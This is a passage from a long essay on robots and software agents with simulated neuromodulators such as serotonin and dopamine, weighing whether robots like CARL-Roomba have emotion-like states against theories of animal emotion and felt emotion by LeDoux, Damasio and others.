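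It is weak confirmation, because the wiring they chose makes dopamine increase activity in the thalamus, and firing in a simulated thalamus doesn't measure how hard a computer is working. Four corners of the cube have high dopamine, so a burst of it can't distinguish fear from anger, joy or interest. They planned to add serotonin next, to separate four of the emotions, and then noradrenaline, to separate all eight.

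### Four channels with nothing attached

Simulated neuromodulators also appear in software without a body. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system for agents built on large language models. One component has four channels, for dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Each has a background level of 0.5 and bursts that decay with a half-life of five minutes, and dopamine and serotonin oppose each other with a coefficient of −0.3. Bering takes this opposition from the 2002 theory of Daw, Kakade and Dayan, which Dayan later rejected.

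The channels are meant to adjust settings, as in Doya's scheme, but some of the assignments differ. Noradrenaline sets the learning rate, dopamine the tendency to explore, serotonin the speed at which memories consolidate, and acetylcholine the share of attention given to new information.

Two of the channels also appear in a formula for how surprising a new fact is:

effective surprise = raw surprise × (1 + 0.3 × NA − 0.2 × 5-HT)

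The system should merge the fact into an existing memory if the adjusted surprise is below 0.7, and store it as a new memory otherwise. With a raw surprise of 0.6 and noradrenaline and serotonin both at 0.5, the adjusted surprise is 0.63, so the system merges the fact. If noradrenaline rises to 0.9 and serotonin falls to 0.3, the adjusted surprise is 0.73, so the system stores a new memory.

In a corrected version of the article from October 2026, however, Bering reports that the channels rise and fall but have no effect, because no part of the production system uses any of the four settings. ZenBrain answered 47.7% of the questions correctly in a standard memory test, but the test used a port of one scoring routine rather than the whole system, so the score is not evidence for or against the neuromodulators.

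If CARL-Roomba's serotonin unit were disconnected, people would easily notice, because the robot would stop going to the wall after a flash. In software where simulated chemistry is meant to improve memory subtly, the chemistry can do nothing for a long time without anyone noticing. Switching the channels off and measuring the difference would also reveal the fault, but people watching a robot make this check almost automatically.

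### Few new robots

Robots that combine several simulated neuromodulators seem to have become rare, and CARL-Roomba has no clear successor from 2025 or 2026. Controllers that simulate a single chemical are easier to find. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, for example, simulated dopamine drives a robot's motivation and learning in five scenarios.

The closest recent work, *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026), comes from a member of Prescott's team and used only simulated robots. It simulated pairs of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, in a walled square with a feeding area that they could detect only by driving over it. In some runs, a neural network with some memory had full control of the robots. In others, the Sheffield basal ganglia model chose between the network and built-in routines for exploring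 and avoiding obstacles. An evolutionary algorithm improved the network over 150 generations.

The robots spent 59% of their time on the food when the network controlled them, but only 36% with the basal ganglia model, even when evolution could also adjust the model's priorities and its two dopamine settings. The built-in routines kept interrupting the network's search, and the avoidance reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle just when the two needed to share the food. Dopamine was probably not the problem, because evolution left both settings close to their original 0.20 in two of the three runs. Several CARL-Roombas in one pen could have the same trouble, since their reflexes are also suited to a robot operating alone.

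### Real floors and simulated ones

Krichmar would not count the e-pucks as neurorobots, because they exist only in software. In 2010 he objected that simulations contain the designer's hidden bias and lack the noise of a real environment, and both objections apply to the e-pucks.

Montes-Gonzalez found two errors in his simulator by checking the simulated robot against known speeds. The robot was meant to slide on a small box under its body, as it does in the manufacturer-style model he started from, but in his simulator the box dragged on the floor. A hidden margin of about a millimetre around the wheels also made the robot 5% too fast. Checks like this only catch errors in what someone thinks to check, so others could remain in the simulator.

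But simulations have improved a great deal since 2010. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* (2026) describes a soft robot arm with artificial muscles. The researchers trained its neural networks on a simulated arm and were surprised to find that the networks needed no further training to control the real one. The real arm could draw the emblem of Peking University in under two minutes. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review, treats realistic simulated bodies, as well as robots, as a way to test theories of animal behaviour.

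This makes it useful to separate having a body from having a physical body. Prescott's study gives the best evidence that a body of some kind matters. His group first ran the basal ganglia model alone, with every combination of salience for two competing actions. At high dopamine, the model predicted that the robot would mix its movements. The robot did, but it also switched routines more often, which the model alone had not predicted.

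The cause was feedback through the environment. While the robot followed a wall, a little of the "seek cylinder" movement leaked into its steering and pushed it off course. It lost contact with the wall, so the salience of wall following dropped and another routine took over. To confirm this, Prescott and colleagues ran 90 more trials with a filter that gave the winning routine full control. With the filter, the robot at high dopamine avoided open space for 45 seconds before it started to forage, compared with 32 seconds without it.

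A model would need a body to show this effect, but a simulated body would probably be enough. It would need sensors that sometimes fail to detect the wall and wheels that sometimes slip, both of which a careful programmer can simulate.

Krichmar and Hwu point out that the shape of a robot's body can also simplify its controller. CARL-Roomba is round, so it can turn on the spot beside a wall without catching a corner, and its controller needs little more than a "turn clockwise" command to handle collisions. A simulated disc would have the same advantage, however.

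### CARL-Roomba without the pen

Most of the 2013 results follow from the equations as long as an object appears at some point, so they don't require a pen of any kind.

Krichmar's point about bias also applies less to this robot than to one that has to learn to see, because he defined in advance what counts as an object. Using a real laser can lead to errors in applying this definition, but it can't show that the definition was poor.

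Real bumps matter more because each one that gets through the filter raises both tonic levels, so their frequency affects the robot's mood. In the intact robot, one bump a minute would let tonic serotonin fall from 2 to about 1.2 by the time the light comes on, while one every 20 seconds would hold it at about 2. In the pen, the robot's driving determined the rate. Anyone who simulated the bumps by drawing them at random would have to choose a rate, and that choice would determine much of the result.

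The same goes for the differences between runs. Whether the robot is facing the object when its serotonin has fallen far enough depends on wheel slip, sensor errors and where its random search has taken it. In a simulation, the robot with the OFC cut might well have ignored the flash more or less often.

However, a bare pen has little of the variety that Krichmar values. The group's park robot supports his view better. Tall buildings disrupted its GPS, and a programmer simulating a walk in the park might easily have left them out.

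A fairly simple experiment would show how much the pen contributed. It would run the same controller fifty times in each of three settings and score every run the same way. The first setting is the real pen. The second is a physics simulation with sensor noise copied from measurements of the real robot. In the third, the controller has no body and receives a recording of the lights, bumps and objects from another run, regardless of the actions it selects. Psychologists call this third setting a yoked control.

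If the first two gave the same results, the physical hardware would have added little to a good simulation. If the third also matched, the loop from action to sensing would not have mattered either. The recovery after the flash would probably appear in all three, but the effects of bumps probably would not, because a recorded bump can arrive when the controller has chosen to drive across open floor.

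### A timer instead of serotonin

A robot programmed with three simpler rules would probably be hard to tell from the intact CARL-Roomba in the single-flash test. After a bright light, it would follow the walls for 90 seconds. Otherwise, it would approach any object in view. It would ignore a bump if there had been another in the last ten seconds.

The two should differ when events combine in ways that the rules don't cover. With simulated serotonin, a second flash adds to whatever remains of the first, but the equations give only a small effect. If the second flash begins 30 seconds after the first ends, the intact robot's caution lasts roughly ten seconds longer than after a single flash, partly because the filter has not fully recovered. A timer that restarted with each flash would come close to that. Interactions between lights, bumps and objects over a long run would be a harder test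 for the rules.

Krichmar didn't make this comparison, since all seven of his variants have simulated neuromodulators. The nearest comparisons come from other systems. Zou's goal-guessing network beat a simple rule, but the test used images of digits rather than a robot. In *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, Girard and colleagues put the Sheffield model on a Lego robot that had to find places to "ingest" and "digest" to survive. The robot dithered less and saved energy with the model, compared with a rule that always picks the strongest option.

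Montes-Gonzalez measured the dithering in a test without a task. Given two equally strong options and a noisy input, the model switched twice in 1,000 steps, while a rule that always took the larger value switched 500 times. A programmer could get much of the same benefit by requiring a new option to be clearly stronger before the robot switches. Simple rules sometimes work better. At the two highest dopamine levels where Prescott's robot could still finish the task, it needed an average of 21 separate bouts of behaviour, compared with 9 when the winner-takes-all filter was on.

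## Whether the robots have emotion-like states

CARL-Roomba stays near the walls for most of a minute after a bright flash, and Krichmar calls this behaviour "anxious". The claim that the robot really has something like anxiety rests on an argument with two premises:

1. A state is emotion-like if it plays certain causal roles, whether or not anyone feels it.
2. A raised tonic serotonin level in CARL-Roomba plays those roles.

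If both premises are true, the robot has an anxiety-like state. Premise 1 depends on which roles count, and researchers who study emotion in animals have proposed quite different ones.

### Which roles count

The suffix in "anxiety-like" comes from animal research. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that researchers use it when they take no position on whether the animal consciously experiences the state.

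The neuroscientists Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that particular stimuli trigger and that causes behaviour, bodily changes and, in humans, feelings. The feeling is one effect of the emotion and not a part of it, so a fly could have an emotion without feeling anything. They give four properties that help to distinguish such a state from a reflex:

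- Scalability means that the state comes in degrees. A change in intensity can also change the kind of behaviour, as when an animal freezes at a distant predator but runs from a close one.
- Valence means that the state is positive or negative. It often shows in pairs of opposite behaviours, of which approach and withdrawal are the simplest.
- Persistence means that the state outlasts its cause. Fruit flies stay unusually active for a while after a series of air puffs has ended.
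- Generalization means that a state caused by one event affects the response to others. Honeybees became more "pessimistic" about an ambiguous smell after experimenters had shaken them.

This broad definition depends on a choice of features. *Animal emotion*, a critical discussion of such definitions, points out that they take some key features of human emotion and apply the word "emotion" to whatever has them. Choosing different features would change which animals count as having emotions, and presumably which robots do.

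In *The Neuromodulatory Basis of Emotion*, Fellous (1999) proposes that an emotional state is the whole pattern of neuromodulation in the brain at a given moment, including which chemicals are acting and where. Lövheim's cube, by contrast, includes only the amounts of three chemicals. Fellous also ranks behaviours by how much neuromodulation can alter them. The knee-jerk reflex ranks lowest, because its circuit undergoes little modulation, and thinking ranks highest.

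Fellous doesn't take this proposal to mean that every robot with simulated neuromodulators is emotional. Some modulation has nothing to do with emotion, such as the way the sight of water can increase thirst. He also concedes that the patterns may vary too much to identify an emotional state from them, and that he has no evidence yet that his approach is useful in practice.

In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, LeDoux (2012) prefers not to use emotion words for animals' internal states. He recommends keeping words like "fear" for conscious feelings and studying "survival circuits", which handle defence, feeding, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. A defence circuit activated by a threat can trigger innate responses, raise arousal, direct attention to the threat and start forming memories. LeDoux calls the combined result a "global organismic state".

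In LeDoux's vocabulary, CARL-Roomba could be said to have, at most, a very simple defence circuit. The circuit's trigger is realistic, since he lists bright open spaces among the innate threats for rodents. His advice would change the wording of the conclusion, but it would not settle how much the robot's internal state affects its behaviour.

*Why emotion research is stuck*, an essay in The Transmitter, provides a much stricter test by calling for studies of how organisms infer indirect threats and understand changing contexts. CARL-Roomba would fail this test because it would never learn to treat a click as a warning, even if the click always came five seconds before the flash. The robot has a better chance of meeting Anderson and Adolphs's criteria, so those are the ones to apply in detail.

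### Persistence and scalability

The tonic serotonin level clearly meets the persistence criterion, because a ten-second flash raises it for well over a minute. Persistence is harder to judge from the behaviour, because CARL-Roomba keeps following a wall until an event interrupts it, even if its serotonin has already returned to baseline.

The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering emotion in the brain* (2018) describes how researchers look for a neural state that lasts as long as an animal's freezing at a looming shadow. Matching the state to the behaviour in this way would be misleading in CARL-Roomba, where the behaviour can outlast the state. It would be better to show the robot an object at different delays after the flash and record when it stops retreating and starts to approach.

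The evidence for scalability is more mixed. Several frightening events raise serotonin in the network more than one does. But the controller treats brightness as either above or below a threshold, so a light just over it has the same effect as a floodlight. The behaviour is also all-or-nothing. A light pushes the cautious frontal units over the threshold for action whether tonic serotonin is 1 or 2, so the robot starts one of the same two routines at the same speed.

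Anderson and Adolphs allow a graded state to produce sudden switches in behaviour, but in their examples the switches follow an order. As a threat gets closer, an octopus first camouflages itself, then squirts ink and jets away. Random noise determines whether CARL-Roomba follows the wall or heads for its dock, so it doesn't switch from the first to the second as serotonin rises from moderate to high.

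A programmer could easily fix this by making the robot drive faster as its serotonin rises, or by having it use the dock only at the highest levels. Prescott's basal ganglia robot already has graded movement, but the experimenters set the dopamine level that produces it, and that level stays constant whatever happens to the robot.

### Who decides what is bad for the robot

Valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, may matter more than the other criteria. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers broadly agree that valence is the defining feature of emotions, moods and similar states.

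CARL-Roomba's behavior outwardly resembles valence, with one pair of routines for approach and another for withdrawal. Krichmar decided which events go with which pair. If he had connected the light to dopamine instead of serotonin, the robot would have tended to drive into the open after a flash, and nothing in it would have detected an error.

One could object that a mouse doesn't choose what it finds good or bad either. Evolution gave it an aversion to bright open spaces, much as Krichmar gave one to the robot, so the aversion's outside origin can't disqualify the robot from having emotion-like states.

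Bright open spaces are bad for a mouse regardless of its wiring, because a mouse that liked them would still be easier for a predator to catch. But light doesn't harm CARL-Roomba, and the wall doesn't protect it from anything. The case for valence is stronger for Cañamero's motivation-based robots if their energy variable tracks a real battery, because a robot with an empty battery stops working whatever its designer calls the variable.

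### One bump, two responses

The best evidence for generalization in CARL-Roomba is its response to a bump, which excites both serotonin and dopamine. The equations give these activities for a bump at different tonic levels, with average random baselines:

| Tonic serotonin | Tonic dopamine | Serotonin activity | Dopamine activity | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.18 | Retreat |
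| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.34 | Usually retreat |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | Usually explore |

So the robot can respond differently to the same bump if a flash came before it. This is quite close to the honeybee experiment, in which shaking affected the response to an ambiguous smell. The table also shows that low serotonin alone doesn't make a bump lead to exploration. Tonic dopamine must also be above roughly 1.2, which usually requires a recent object or bump. In Krichmar's example run with fast serotonin decay, the bump that sent the robot exploring came ten seconds after an object.

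The generalization is still limited, because the robot responds to only three kinds of event. Anderson and Adolphs write that many causes can "fan in" to one emotional state and many effects can "fan out" from it. Fear in a mammal can raise the heart rate, release stress hormones, and change attention, memory and behaviour. In CARL-Roomba, two kinds of event raise serotonin, and serotonin affects the two cautious routines and dopamine. It does not affect how fast the robot drives, how well it detects objects or what it remembers.

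A state doesn't need a minimum number of causes and effects to count as emotion-like. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* argues that emotions across species share the fan-in and fan-out arrangement but differ in its extent, with insects behaving in rather stereotyped ways. CARL-Roomba would be at the very bottom of that range.

Anderson and Adolphs also propose an "acid test" for a central state, which is that disturbing it should change several of its outputs together. Their example is the fruit fly's body clock. Altering the clock's own genes changes many daily rhythms together, whereas altering the genes behind one rhythm changes only that rhythm.

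Krichmar's changes to the serotonin time constant look like a weak version of such a test. With slower decay, the robot spent more time on its cautious routines and less on its curious ones, but it can run only one routine at a time, so more time on one pair means less on the other. A more convincing test would need outputs that can vary independently. For example, if serotonin also affected driving speed and the distance at which the robot reacts to an object, an experimenter could check whether these changed together with the choice of routine.

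The robot fits Fellous's proposal less well. Serotonin in CARL-Roomba hardly modulates anything, because it acts as an ordinary excitatory input to the cautious frontal units and an ordinary inhibitory input to dopamine. The acetylcholine and noradrenaline units do modulate, because their summed activity multiplies other signals. LeDoux similarly describes neuromodulators as regulating neural activity rather than starting it, but in this robot serotonin provides most of the input that starts a cautious routine. The routines run the same way at every serotonin level, so they resemble Fellous's unmodulated reflexes.

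### A vehicle, a timer and a robot with new names

Comparing CARL-Roomba with simpler machines helps to show whether its internal state adds anything. One such machine is a vehicle described by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, with two light sensors, each connected to the wheel on its own side. If a lamp on the left gives readings of 0.8 on the left and 0.4 on the right, the left wheel turns twice as fast and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. People watching it speed away might well call it afraid.

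Another is a robot with a timer that makes it follow the wall for exactly 90 seconds after a flash, whatever else happens.

| | CARL-Roomba | Timer robot | Braitenberg vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect outlasts the light | Yes, and fades gradually | Yes, for exactly 90 seconds | No |
| Stronger light has a stronger effect | No, but repeated events add up | No | Yes, it drives faster |
| Opposite behaviours | Withdrawal and approach | Withdrawal only | One or the other, depending on the wiring |
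| Light changes the response to later events | Yes, to bumps and objects | Only by making it ignore them | No |

The vehicle scales its behaviour to the stimulus better than CARL-Roomba does, which shows that scalability alone is weak evidence of an emotion-like state. It has no state between its sensors and its wheels, so when the lamp goes off, both readings fall to zero and the vehicle stops. An experimenter could make it more or less "afraid" only by changing the light or the wiring.

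Anderson and Adolphs argue that a robot without a central emotion state has no emotions by definition, however convincing its behaviour. They are replying to people who regard insects as complicated robots made up of reflexes and cite Braitenberg in support. An insect with a central emotion state, they say, isn't a "robot" in this sense. They add that it may someday be possible to build approximations of these states in a computer. CARL-Roomba has a central variable that causes its behaviour, so it isn't just imitating the outward signs of fear.

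The timer is a harder case because it also has an internal state, but while it runs, it completely determines what the robot does. Tonic serotonin only makes some responses more likely, and dopamine can override it, even during a flash. Bumps also raise tonic serotonin, so it has more than one cause.

However, a programmer could close this gap in small steps. Bumps could add time to the timer. The timer could affect only the response to the next event, instead of dictating the routine. Objects could start a second timer that competes with the first. The result would be much like CARL-Roomba, except that its timers would run down at a constant rate. No step obviously turns a timer into an emotion-like state, so it makes more sense to ask how many of an emotion's roles a state plays than whether it is emotion-like. CARL-Roomba's simulated serotonin plays a few more of these roles than the timer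 does.

A third comparison changes only the names in the robot's program. Suppose serotonin becomes A, dopamine becomes B and the four routines become routines 1 to 4. The robot works and behaves as before. If CARL-Roomba has an emotion-like state, the renamed robot has it too, so the word "serotonin" can't be part of the evidence for that state.

In the renamed program, a level called A rises after a light, stays raised for a minute or two and makes routines 1 and 2 more likely. A researcher who had only this program would have little reason to conclude that A was serotonin. A stress hormone might be a better guess. LeDoux notes that hormones act more slowly than the brain's own modulators and can therefore prolong a defensive state.

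Krichmar interprets the robot's behavior as anxious, but the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might call routines 1 and 2 "edge cleaning" and "recharging" and consider the robot diligent.

### The trouble with "anxious"

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned programmers about such names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, especially himself. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's remedy, which is to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

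Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same problem in AI benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to measure. CARL-Roomba has both kinds of name, since one of its units is labelled "serotonin" and the score for its behaviour is labelled "anxious".

The score is the more serious problem, because anyone relying on it can assume the conclusion without noticing. Krichmar reports that high serotonin made the robot anxious. In McDermott's style, the same result would read, "When level A decayed more slowly, the robot spent more time in routines 1 and 2." This is true and worth knowing, but nobody would take it as evidence of an emotion. Calling the robot anxious requires a further reason to think that routines 1 and 2 express anxiety, and the score can't provide one.

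Krichmar could reply that "anxious" is an operational label that refers only to a measurement. Researchers use "anxiety-like" in the same way for rodents in the open-field test, and if that is acceptable, the same usage should be acceptable for robots.

Krichmar's score is defensible because he defines "anxious" as time spent in two named routines, so a careful reader knows what he measured. But he also suggests that the robot experiments may be informative about anxiety, autism, attention deficit disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The definition alone gives no reason to expect this. The suggestion depends on a real similarity between the robot's state and a human or animal one.

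Researchers have tried to establish such a similarity in rodents. La-Vu, Tobias and colleagues (2020) explain in *To Approach or Avoid* that tests like the open field create a conflict between exploring a new place and avoiding danger. They review whether drugs that treat anxiety in people change the animals' behaviour as expected, and which brain circuits are involved. If an anti-anxiety drug makes a mouse enter the centre of the open field more often, this supports the anxiety label, because the experimenter did not build the mouse to respond that way.

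The drug evidence is weaker than one might expect. The usual reference drug is diazepam (Valium). *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* draws on a review of 2,476 results from mouse tests. In comparable test conditions, diazepam increased and decreased the number of floor squares that mice crossed in the open field almost equally often. A mouse that explores less may also be sedated by the drug rather than anxious, so researchers can explain a result in either direction after seeing it.

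*Diazepam causes sedative rather than anxiolytic effects in C57BL/6J mice* reports tests on 234 mice in the open field and the elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. No dose of diazepam made the mice less anxious in the maze, and the highest dose made them move less and avoid the open arms more.

Other drugs give more consistent results. *The effect of SSRIs on unconditioned anxiety*, a meta-analysis of animal studies, found that SSRIs, which slow serotonin re-uptake, reduced anxiety-like behaviour in three of four tests, but slower re-uptake increases such behaviour in CARL-Roomba.

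Some of the best recent support for interpreting wall-hugging as a sign of an emotion-like state comes from fruit flies. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) tracked single flies for ten minutes in circular arenas one centimetre wide. They measured how closely the flies kept to the wall and, separately, how much they walked.

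After a day of isolation, hunger and constant shaking, the flies walked more and stayed closer to the wall. A day with food and other flies, including females, reversed both changes. Heat and electric shocks also increased wall-following. Diazepam reduced it without changing how much the flies walked, so sedation is an unlikely explanation. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction for diazepam, apparently by mistake.)

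Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues also manipulated the flies' neuromodulators. Silencing a group of dopamine neurons that signal reward increased wall-following, and activating them decreased it. This agrees with CARL-Roomba, in which less dopamine means more caution. The serotonin results agree less well. Wall-following decreased both when the flies had more of the serotonin transporter and when they had less. Having less transporter slows re-uptake, which in the robot should only increase caution. The decrease with less transporter also contradicts an earlier fly study.

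The fly evidence isn't conclusive, because flies follow walls partly to explore them. But hunger, shocks, company and a drug all affected wall-following, mostly in the direction the anxiety interpretation predicts, and any of these tests could have contradicted that interpretation. CARL-Roomba has no comparable results, since its wiring made wall-following after a flash almost certain.

Krichmar can read the robot's simulated tonic serotonin level directly, whereas researchers studying a mouse need indirect evidence that an internal state such as anxiety lies behind its behaviour. He therefore knows that the robot's state exists and what it does, and he can fairly call it a lasting tendency to withdraw. To call it anxiety-like in a stronger sense, he would need to find that it resembles an animal's anxiety in some way he hadn't built in.

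A simulated drug could provide such a test. Diazepam strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, so a crude robot version would double every inhibitory weight in the controller. Krichmar didn't tune the robot for this, so the result could count for or against the comparison. If the doubled inhibition between frontal units acts only through the gate, the equations suggest that a robot with both tonic levels at 1 would stop responding to lights, bumps and objects and continue its current routine. That looks more like sedation than reduced anxiety, although doubling is an arbitrary dose and a smaller one might have a different effect.

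## What would be missing for felt emotion

A robot could pass every test for an anxiety-like state and still feel nothing, because those tests only concern what the state does. Researchers disagree about how feelings arise, even in people. But their theories set fairly definite conditions for feeling, and a controller with twelve units is simple enough to check against them.

A neuromodulator level alone is unlikely to be a feeling. Chiba and Krichmar (2020), in *Neurobiologically Inspired Self-Monitoring Systems*, write that serotonin typically contributes to feelings of well-being and safety but may trigger anxious states under high threat. So the same high level could accompany either contentment or dread. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (2009) describes neuromodulators and emotions as linked but not identical. It raises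 the question of what makes regulation by neuromodulators emotional when the automatic regulation inside single neurons is not. Depending on the theory, the missing element is a self, a body at risk, an inherited brain circuit or a goal.

### What Krichmar has claimed

Krichmar calls CARL-Roomba "anxious" and "comfortable", but he doesn't claim that it feels anything. He and the neuroscientist Andrea Chiba divide self-monitoring into three levels. The lowest covers reflexes and movement. The middle covers homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions such as temperature stable, and allostasis, which predicts the body's needs and adjusts its targets to meet them. The highest covers planning, attention and memory.

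Chiba and Krichmar use CARL-Roomba as an example of the middle level, though it has no internal condition to keep stable. It shows only how neuromodulators can change a robot's general mode of behaviour. Another of their examples, a six-legged robot built by Cully and colleagues, is much closer to self-monitoring. When one of its legs was damaged, it detected the problem, used a model of itself to compare other ways of walking, and switched to the one predicted to work best.

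Chiba and Krichmar also separate self-monitoring from self-awareness. People regulate their heartbeat without noticing it, although they can usually bring it to mind. Awareness may use energy, but they suggest it helps an animal distinguish its own distress from another's. They say that conscious experience "is not considered here".

*Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact* (Krichmar, 2021) lists ten steps that Edelman proposed for building a conscious machine. Edelman had not previously wanted to build one. In 2006, Krichmar told colleagues at the Neurosciences Institute about a conference that included a symposium on machine consciousness. Edelman said that the time had come and listed the steps while Krichmar took notes. Krichmar warns that his memory of the meeting might be faulty.

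The early steps concern the brain's architecture, value systems, the body and motor control. The later ones include general learning, communication, thought and language, ending with a "kindergarten" in which the machine learns from a teacher. Krichmar strongly believes that this is the "correct roadmap toward creation of machine consciousness". He also says nobody has dealt adequately with any of the steps, let alone combined them all in one system.

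Krichmar chose to work on step three, value systems, when he moved to Irvine. A value system is supposed to promote changes in connections. CARL-Roomba's dopamine and serotonin units don't do this, so they only partly implement even this step. Darwin VII came closer eleven years earlier by learning from its simulated sense of taste.

Edelman's list specifies ten parts to build, and Krichmar gives little argument in his notes that a machine with all of them would feel anything. That argument has to come from theories of feeling.

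### Being in a state and representing it

LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, define fear as the conscious feeling of being in danger. In their example, someone sees a snake at their feet. The person's cortex combines this sight with facts about snakes, the person's memories about themselves, and a "fear schema", which is stored knowledge about dangerous situations and how people react to them. This produces a representation of oneself in danger, but the person is not yet conscious of it. The person feels fear when the brain forms a second representation, of the first.

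When a person faces a threat, circuits centred on the amygdala make them freeze, speed up the heart and trigger the release of neuromodulators. These reactions influence the feeling of fear, but LeDoux and Brown don't count them as fear. In experiments they cite, threatening images that people did not consciously see activated the amygdala and caused bodily reactions, but the people reported no fear. People with amygdala damage can still feel afraid, although their bodily reactions to threats are impaired.

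If this theory is right, CARL-Roomba's serotonin corresponds to one of the nonconscious inputs to fear. That input might not even be necessary, since LeDoux and Brown think people can fear death, for example, without any activity in these circuits.

The closest thing in CARL-Roomba to a higher-order representation is the connection from the frontal wall-follow and find-home units back to serotonin, which Krichmar interprets as a signal that the robot has "handled" the event. Through this connection, one part of the controller at least responds to the state of another. But the units inhibit serotonin without representing it, much as a car's brake slows the wheels without measuring their speed.

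In the model's equations, the attentional filter lets very little of the serotonin signal reach the frontal units between events. If tonic serotonin falls from 2 to 1, the wall-follow unit's activity drops by only about 0.02, while random noise moves it between roughly 0.14 and 0.56. The unit's activity at these times therefore gives almost no information about how "anxious" the robot is. During an event, serotonin drives the unit strongly, but the program uses this activity as a command to follow a wall, never as information about the robot's own condition.

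A minimal addition would be a unit that estimates the robot's serotonin from other signs, such as a recent flash or wall-following. This estimate could be wrong, since the robot may still be following a wall long after its serotonin has returned to normal, only because no event has interrupted it. The possibility of error shows that the estimate is separate from the state.

The robot would also need a simple fear schema, such as "recent threat, withdrawal, high serotonin". If the program detected two of these, it would fill in the third. Similarly, LeDoux and Brown write that people may notice that they are freezing and their heart is racing, and interpret this as fear. The program would then have to mark the danger as the robot's own, to distinguish it from a threat to another robot. Finally, another unit would have to represent the result, since LeDoux and Brown hold that the first representation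 is nonconscious.

A programmer could write all of this in a few dozen lines of code, but few people would believe the robot then felt fear. LeDoux and Brown could reply that the addition is still far too small. They think of the self as memories about who you are and what has happened to you, and CARL-Roomba has no such memories.

LeDoux and Brown set a standard that even a mouse might not meet. They think an animal could perhaps be conscious of danger, but they would not call its state an emotion unless it was also aware of itself. By their theory, then, making CARL-Roomba more like a mouse might never be enough for it to feel emotion. Other theorists, such as the philosopher Ned Block, reject the need for a higher-order representation and hold that a state can be conscious even if the person has no cognitive access to it.

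### A body that can fail

*Probing for consciousness in machines* summarises the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory, in which emotions are unconscious reactions to events and feelings are the brain's representations of those reactions. The lowest level of consciousness in the theory is a representation of the state of the body, which these reactions change. Under this theory, CARL-Roomba's retreat from the light might count as a very simple emotion. But none of the robot's units represents the state of its body, so it lacks even the lowest level of consciousness.

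Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, argue that the first conscious states to evolve were feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain, which inform an organism that its life is going well or badly. Bacteria and plants detect what they need and respond to it, often in ways that look intelligent, but the Damasios think they do so without feeling because they have no nervous system to represent their own condition. If the Damasios are right, a robot's sensible responses to light and touch are not evidence that it feels.

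In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) apply this approach to robots. They complain that people often define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. In response, they propose a machine that has to keep itself in working order. They suggest that, under certain conditions, such a machine might acquire something like feeling, which would motivate it and help it evaluate what it does.

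CARL-Roomba clearly lacks what felt emotion would require, since nothing in the pen threatens it and its controller ignores its battery. The phone-controlled car is a more interesting case because it looks for virtual food when its energy variable is low.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, give definitions that help to judge whether this is enough. The article, which Damasio co-wrote, is about how machines might learn to adapt and care for others, and it offers no test for feeling. An agent is "sensitive" to a state if that state changes how its sensors, decisions or motors work. It is "mortal" if it can enter a state where all of these stop working and it cannot recover. It is "vulnerable" to the extent that its sensitivity can make it more likely to enter such a state.

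The car's energy variable only partly meets the condition for sensitivity, because it changes the car's decisions but not its camera, compass or wheels. It also doesn't make the car mortal. If the variable reached zero, the equations would produce the car's strongest possible response to food, but the phone and motors would keep running on their real batteries. The only harm to the car would be a worse score in the experiment.

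Both robots have real batteries, and a flat battery would disable either one. Each therefore has half of what the theory requires, because its body can fail but its controller doesn't monitor the battery. The car's controller instead monitors something that can't cause a failure.

The obvious improvement is to replace the virtual energy with a measurement of the real battery. The designer could also let a low charge slow the wheels and shorten the range of the sensors, so that the car had fewer ways to save itself as the charge ran down. This would fit Christov-Moore and colleagues' definitions much better and come closer to Man and Damasio's proposal, although Man and Damasio also wanted soft materials.

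*Need is All You Need* (2022) describes a software version of the same idea, a neural network that sorts objects into categories and is itself "needful and vulnerable" in relation to those objects. The aim was to help the network adapt when the correct categories changed. This could show that vulnerability is useful for learning, but a useful response to need isn't necessarily a felt one. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) raises the remaining question of what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about it.

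Damasio's more recent work suggests that a battery reading would not be enough. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) examines how the nervous system senses the body's interior, a process called interoception. Around 80% of the fibres in the mammalian vagus nerve, which connects the internal organs to the brain, lack myelin, the insulation around faster nerve fibres. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore affect signals anywhere along these fibres. Some of the brain regions involved in interoception are also exposed to substances in the blood.

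Singer and Damasio conclude that nerves and body "comingle" in a continuous, graded process, and that this produces feelings such as hunger. A battery sensor, by contrast, sends a number along an insulated wire, and the battery's chemistry has no direct effect on the program that reads it. Singer and Damasio consider today's AI poorly suited to modelling interoception, though they see some promise in hardware that retains traces of earlier signals.

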